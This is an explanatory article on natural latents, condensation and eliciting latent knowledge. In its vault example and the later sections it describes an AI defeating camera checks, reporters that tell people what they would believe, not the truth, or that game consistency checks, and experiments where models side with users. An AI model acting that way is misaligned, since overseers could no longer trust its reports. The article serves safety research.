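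Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is nearly as good. The *$500 bounty problem*, in which they offered a prize for a proof in April 2025, gives the intuition that one can discard a latent's random bits and keep the useful ones. If Carol writes the coin's bias as a binary fraction, the first digit shows whether it is above one half, which is nearly the same as the median. Later digits are increasingly hard to determine from either batch.

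In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most nine times that of any stochastic one. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it and found a fatal flaw. One step used an approximation that can fail when probabilities are small, and with Lorell's help they found cases where the error in that step could grow without limit. They still believed the conjecture. In numerical searches over observables with two possible values, the best deterministic error was never more than about 1.82 times the best stochastic one.

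Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026 with a constant of 1,771, using large language models to write a proof that the Lean proof assistant could check. Others, also using AI systems, have since brought the constant below 7 in another Lean-checked proof, and a computer-assisted counterexample shows that it must be above 2. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the first proof guarantees only that there is a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 17.7 bits, while the newer one guarantees an error below 0.07 bits.

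The theorem has to add the errors because a deterministic latent cannot always match a stochastic one on mediation alone. In the earlier example of a coin copied with 10% errors, a stochastic latent that reveals X1 one time in ten and is otherwise blank has a mediation error of 0.48 bits and a redundancy error of only 0.05 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is slightly too high, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, ten times that of the stochastic latent. Making the stochastic latent blank more often can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

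### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single variable, but people have many concepts, some about a whole scene and others about one object in it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers many latents at once. Each latent has a scope, which is the set of observables it helps to reconstruct.

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Information that two answers share should go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch it twice.

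*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example in which a coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen at random from two on that topic, such as cat and dog. Suppose the topic is filed under all three words, and each word's choice within the topic is filed under that word alone. A question about the first two words then requires 3 bits, which is exactly their joint entropy. Storing each word whole requires 4 bits for the same question, because the topic is stored twice. Filing the topic under only the second and third words also requires 4, since the first word must then be stored whole.

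The topic is an exact natural latent here, because it can be determined from any one word and the words are independent given the topic. Eisenstat proved a more general agreement theorem. If Alice and Bob can each answer every such question from their latents using as little information as possible, then for any scope, the latents with that scope or a broader one contain the same information in both models. An approximate version covers latents that come close to this minimum.

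Demski points out that this minimum is often out of reach. It requires each observable in a latent's scope to be enough on its own to work out the latent. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, relaxes this so that a sufficiently large group of observables is enough. For example, suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of two of them. One sum reveals little about either die, but many sums involving the same die reveal its bias. The theory also ignores how much computation it takes to use the notebooks.

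If the scopes of the latents are different enough, Alice's and Bob's latents should match one to one. Otherwise, a few of Bob's latents together determine each of Alice's. For example, Alice and Bob might both summarise a random walk by its position at a few moments, but choose different moments. Each can then estimate the other's variables from the nearest few of their own. Eisenstat says the existing examples are rather artificial and better ones are needed.

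Both theories take the division into observables as given. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoids calling his starting variables observables partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Carol can learn much about a coin from a batch of 1,000 flips but little from any single flip, so whether there is a shared concept to find can depend on which of these she treats as an observable. Kirchner got a similar result with language models, using word positions as the observables. The method found shared concepts in the openings of children's stories, many of which begin "once upon a time", but none in random web passages.

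A careless division of the observables can also create natural latents. If two crops of a photograph overlap by one pixel and are otherwise independent, the colour of that pixel is a natural latent. Bob's latent must then determine it, but only because of where someone cropped the picture. Wentworth and Lorell usually consider observables separated in space or time, which minds with very different concepts might still divide in the same way. Their theorem assumes this agreement and does not explain how two minds would reach it.

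## Translating an AI's concepts into human ones

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem compares two minds that predict equally well. People who oversee an AI system may be in a harder position, because the AI predicts better than they do but they still want answers in their own terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety.

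Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI to report what it knows, including things that nobody can check. Ontology identification is the special case in which the AI predicts using a probabilistic model with its own ontology, meaning its own set of concepts for modeling the world. The main difficulty is finding what in that model corresponds to a given human concept.

### The diamond in the vault

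In the report's example, an AI operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One component, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for plans that they would rate highly. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a picture of it in front of the camera, can look just as good on video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

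To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the swap somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

The reporter may have to translate between very different variables. A person might think of the diamond's location as a single variable, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor might instead have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The translation is simple in this case, because the reporter only has to find the points that contain the diamond and check which of the person's categories they fall under.

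People train the reporter by labeling situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. A direct translator derives the answer from what the predictor has calculated about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing only the plan and the video. The table shows their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?", assuming that a robber who tampers with the camera makes it show the diamond whether or not it is still there.

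| Camera | Diamond | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Present | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Intact | Gone | Empty stand | No | No |
| Tampered with | Present | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Tampered with | Gone | Diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

They disagree only when the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, which is when the owner most needs the truth. People cannot label this case reliably because it looks the same to them as when the diamond is safe.

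This is a failure of identifiability, because two different reporters fit the data, here the labels, perfectly. More labels from the other three cases would not help, because both reporters give the same answers there. In nonlinear ICA, an auxiliary variable solves a similar problem by changing the latents in ways that the wrong model cannot explain. The equivalent here would be labels from situations where the truth differs from what people believe.

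Labelling mistakes make the problem worse by favouring the human simulator over the direct translator. If someone sees the diamond in a doctored video and answers "yes" when asked whether it is still there, the human simulator fits that label and the direct translator does not.

### Getting better labels

One way to get labels for the missing case is to ask a person to commit the theft, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool an observer, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a human could find. The thief exploits number 9, while an observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would get this case wrong.

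A reporter could instead imitate a more careful observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would also fit the operator's labels, but it would still fail if the AI attacked the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that the assistants might need far more computation than the AI they are helping to check, because some kinds of knowledge may take much less computation to acquire by training a network than by anything resembling human science. People could also try to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best without first working it out themselves, but that model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers. They could then predict the video and still not know how to answer the question.

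### Penalties on the reporter

Since both reporters can fit the labels, Christiano and colleagues also look for penalties that would make training prefer the direct translator because of how it works. They test each proposal by looking for any conceivable situation in which it would fail. Such a counterexample shows that a method is not safe in the worst case, but it may be weak evidence of how often it would fail in practice.

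A penalty on complexity favors the human simulator over the direct translator when the predictor is large enough. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human ones, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. That model stays the same size whatever the predictor, but the dictionary grows as the predictor's variables get further from human concepts. For example, the definition of "a person in the room" gets longer as the predictor goes from modeling the world in terms of solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields.

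A penalty on computation time has a similar weakness. Looking up an answer should take less work than reasoning through a person's entire model of the world, but if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even the lookup could take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to do its own reasoning, some of which could be very hard. The training set would need questions that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. An encrypted message would not work, since it might be too hard for both.

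Another option is to penalise reporters that rely on the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait, in case the robber's fake screen later tears and reveals the theft. But suppose the robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. The predictor can then work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" at that point answers before the direct translator can, and is wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

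People could also look for inconsistencies between answers. For example, a reporter looks suspicious if it mentions tampering when the tampering is obvious, but not in an almost identical situation where the tampering is hidden. The counterexample is a reporter that works out which checks people will make and gives answers that pass them. How hard this is depends mostly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor it could again be easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might give honest answers a large advantage.

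They found that none of the penalties worked in every case they considered, but they did not conclude that the problem was unsolvable. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### How much a few labels can settle

Another argument is that no method could safely extend human concepts from a small set of labels. Suppose a method's reporters never wrongly answer "yes", and always correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the training set. People could add those cases to the training set and repeat the process. If every round added new cases, the process would eventually settle every case, including some where people would first have to decide what they meant by the question.

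Suppose a plan turns an object into its exact mirror image. A mirrored diamond would be as good as the original, but a mirrored dog would seem healthy and then starve, because it could not digest any food on Earth. Whether mirroring matters depends on what people value about diamonds and dogs, and labels for ordinary cases contain no information about that. A method with both guarantees would therefore need information it has no way to get. Proponents of this argument hoped to turn it into a proof that no such method can exist, but they did not find one.

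Critics replied that repeating the process cannot add information, so a method should give its own guesses less weight than the original labels. If each new answer has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that 100 in a row are all right is about 37%. The process could also keep improving forever without reaching the difficult cases. For example, with each repetition, a program that classifies essays could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay.

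Another reply is that a reporter need not answer every question. It could flag unclear cases, and the AI could choose plans with clear results. But it is hard to know which cases are unclear, since a person who has never heard of mirrored molecules would see nothing odd about the dog. This objection is weaker for the vault, where the question has a clear answer in all four cases. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions of this kind.

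### A formal version of the problem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two results about training with feedback. They asked whether an agent that earns as much reward as possible under any change in circumstances will report its own best guess or the evaluator's.

If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such agent gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce either this kind of agent or an honest one. A method that selects agents only by how good their behaviour is cannot guarantee an honest one.

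The second result generalizes the vault problem. It shows that dishonest agents are possible, but not how likely training is to produce one. It also does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings, such as the penalties on complexity and computation.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, which sets aside the problem of different ontologies. The ambiguity remains even then, because an AI could have exactly the human concept of a diamond and still learn to report what people believe about diamonds. Evidence that minds share concepts, such as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, would therefore not be enough to show that an AI will use those concepts to answer honestly.

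### Experiments with easy training cases

The evidence on how networks generalise in practice is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one earlier study in which models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard data, and others in which training on hard data worked better.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested something close to a reporter. They trained a probe, a linear function of a language model's internal state, to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used it to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. To make the choice harder, they added a distracting feature to one solution at random. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed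 with that solution. In others, it had extra punctuation or an unusual tense.

The probe and the other methods tested did worse when the distracting feature was prominent, and none was reliable across all the tests. Some methods used no labels, and combining them with labelled easy examples helped only partly. A character's opinion is a simple version of what a human simulator would report, so these results are some evidence that training can produce the wrong reporter in practice.

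Methods that don't use labels have the opposite problem, because they may find only concepts that already stand out to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The paper's method had no way to find this preference from the question of which poem was better.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues told a model how reliable its evaluator was. The model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a description of a completely strict evaluator, which it had never seen.

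Models trained with the descriptions had a false-positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffling the descriptions during training removed the benefit. The results varied a lot between runs. In six of nine runs, the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it continued to agree with users.

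The description worked somewhat like an auxiliary variable, because it changed which answer earned more when the truth and the user's opinion differed. But training already rewarded the truth whenever s was below 1, and the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can sometimes generalise to a stricter evaluator, which is easier than generalising to questions that no evaluator can answer.

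In all these experiments, the researchers could measure success because they knew the right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it.

### Whether natural latents help

If a human concept is a natural latent over observables that a person and an AI predict equally well, the AI's latents must determine it, so a direct translator for that concept exists. Training may still not find it, because the human simulator may also exist. In the vault example, the AI predicts better than the person, so the condition of equal predictions may not hold.

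Wentworth shows in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that an AI's concepts may not translate into human ones even if the AI and the human make nearly equal predictions, at least when closeness is measured by KL divergence.

Suppose X1 is a random message of a million bits sent down a line, and X2 is what comes out at the other end. Alice is almost certain that the line works and X2 is an exact copy of X1. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and X2 is unrelated random noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion.

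An outcome where X2 equals X1, as Alice expects, has a probability of about 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ in her model and about 2⁻⁵⁰ times that in Bob's. The logarithm of the ratio is 50, so the KL divergence from Alice's predictions to Bob's is about 50 bits. The same reasoning gives about 50 bits in the other direction. This is small compared with the two million bits they are predicting.

Alice's natural latent is the message. It mediates exactly, and she can read it from X1 with certainty and from X2 unless the line is broken. The redundancy error is about a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is empty, because he expects X1 and X2 to share almost no information. It is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are almost exactly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the message and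 Bob's contains none. With longer messages and suitably chosen probabilities, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially compared with the divergence between the predictions.

One commenter on the post objected that Alice and Bob "legitimately live in very epistemically different worlds", and that two networks with slightly different training data, or a network and a human, probably do not differ in this way. There is some support for this objection, because Bob would come to agree with Alice long before the end of the first message. Each matching bit doubles the odds that the line works, so after about 50 matches Bob would think the two theories equally likely, and after 60 he would be 99.9% sure that Alice was right. Another commenter doubted that concepts should survive every small update, since a short scientific paper can overturn a whole theory. On this view, KL divergence is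 the wrong measure of whether two minds are close enough to share concepts.

Wentworth also partly fixes the problem by choosing a different natural latent. For each observable, Alice draws a new value from her predictions given the other observable's actual value, and she uses the two new values as her latent. Bob does the same with his predictions. Alice's new values nearly always reproduce the message and Bob's are nearly always noise, so the latents still differ by about a million bits. Alice and Bob disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but given the same value, their conclusions about the message differ by only about 100 bits on average.

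Wentworth later proved a bound of this kind for any two distributions, but it weakens as the number of observables grows. The latents also contain randomness of their own, so the guarantee that Bob can compute Alice's latent does not directly apply.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* avoids comparing probabilities. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that looks for the shortest computer programs that reproduce its data. In the paper's example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders one. If the customer sorts drinks by colour and the bartender sorts them by alcohol content, the customer may want a blue drink and get a pink one.

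In this version, the observables are strings of data, one for each drink. A latent is a piece of program that several of the shortest descriptions share. Mediation requires that the latent, plus a separate remainder for each string, gives a description of all the strings together that is close to the shortest possible. Redundancy requires that the latent plus a remainder gives a description of each string alone that is close to the shortest possible. If the customer and bartender both find latents that meet these conditions for the same strings, a short program can convert either latent into the other.

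The person and the AI no longer need to agree on probabilities, but they must see the same data, divide it into the same drinks and measure program length on the same kind of computer. They must also compress the data almost perfectly, and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every dataset. A person who knows less physics than the AI probably wouldn't compress the data that well, so this version may fail for the same concepts on which the AI predicts better.

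### Concepts that sensors do not determine

Even if predictions agree, a concept may fail redundancy because the sensor readings don't determine whether it applies. Suppose the four cases in the vault are equally likely. When the camera shows the diamond, the diamond is there in two cases out of three, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The camera shows the diamond three quarters of the time, so the average uncertainty is 0.69 bits, down from 1 bit before checking the camera. If a second camera has the same weakness, the two redundancy errors add up to 1.38 bits. That exceeds the original 1 bit, so the theorem's bound is useless.

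If hidden thefts are rare, they barely affect the average error. Suppose the diamond is visibly missing about half the time, and a hidden theft happens once in a million cases. The redundancy error for each camera is then only about 0.00002 bits. The theorem nearly guarantees a translation, but all the remaining error could fall on the hidden thefts. An AI that searches for plans that look good on camera could make hidden thefts far more common than they were when the average was measured.

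Wentworth has acknowledged that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine. Examples may include whether someone is in pain or has given honest consent. Some of these concepts might become natural latents with better sensors or a different choice of observables, but the theorem does not show how to find them.

He has also warned that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He plans to work out the basic theory of agents first and then apply it to real systems.
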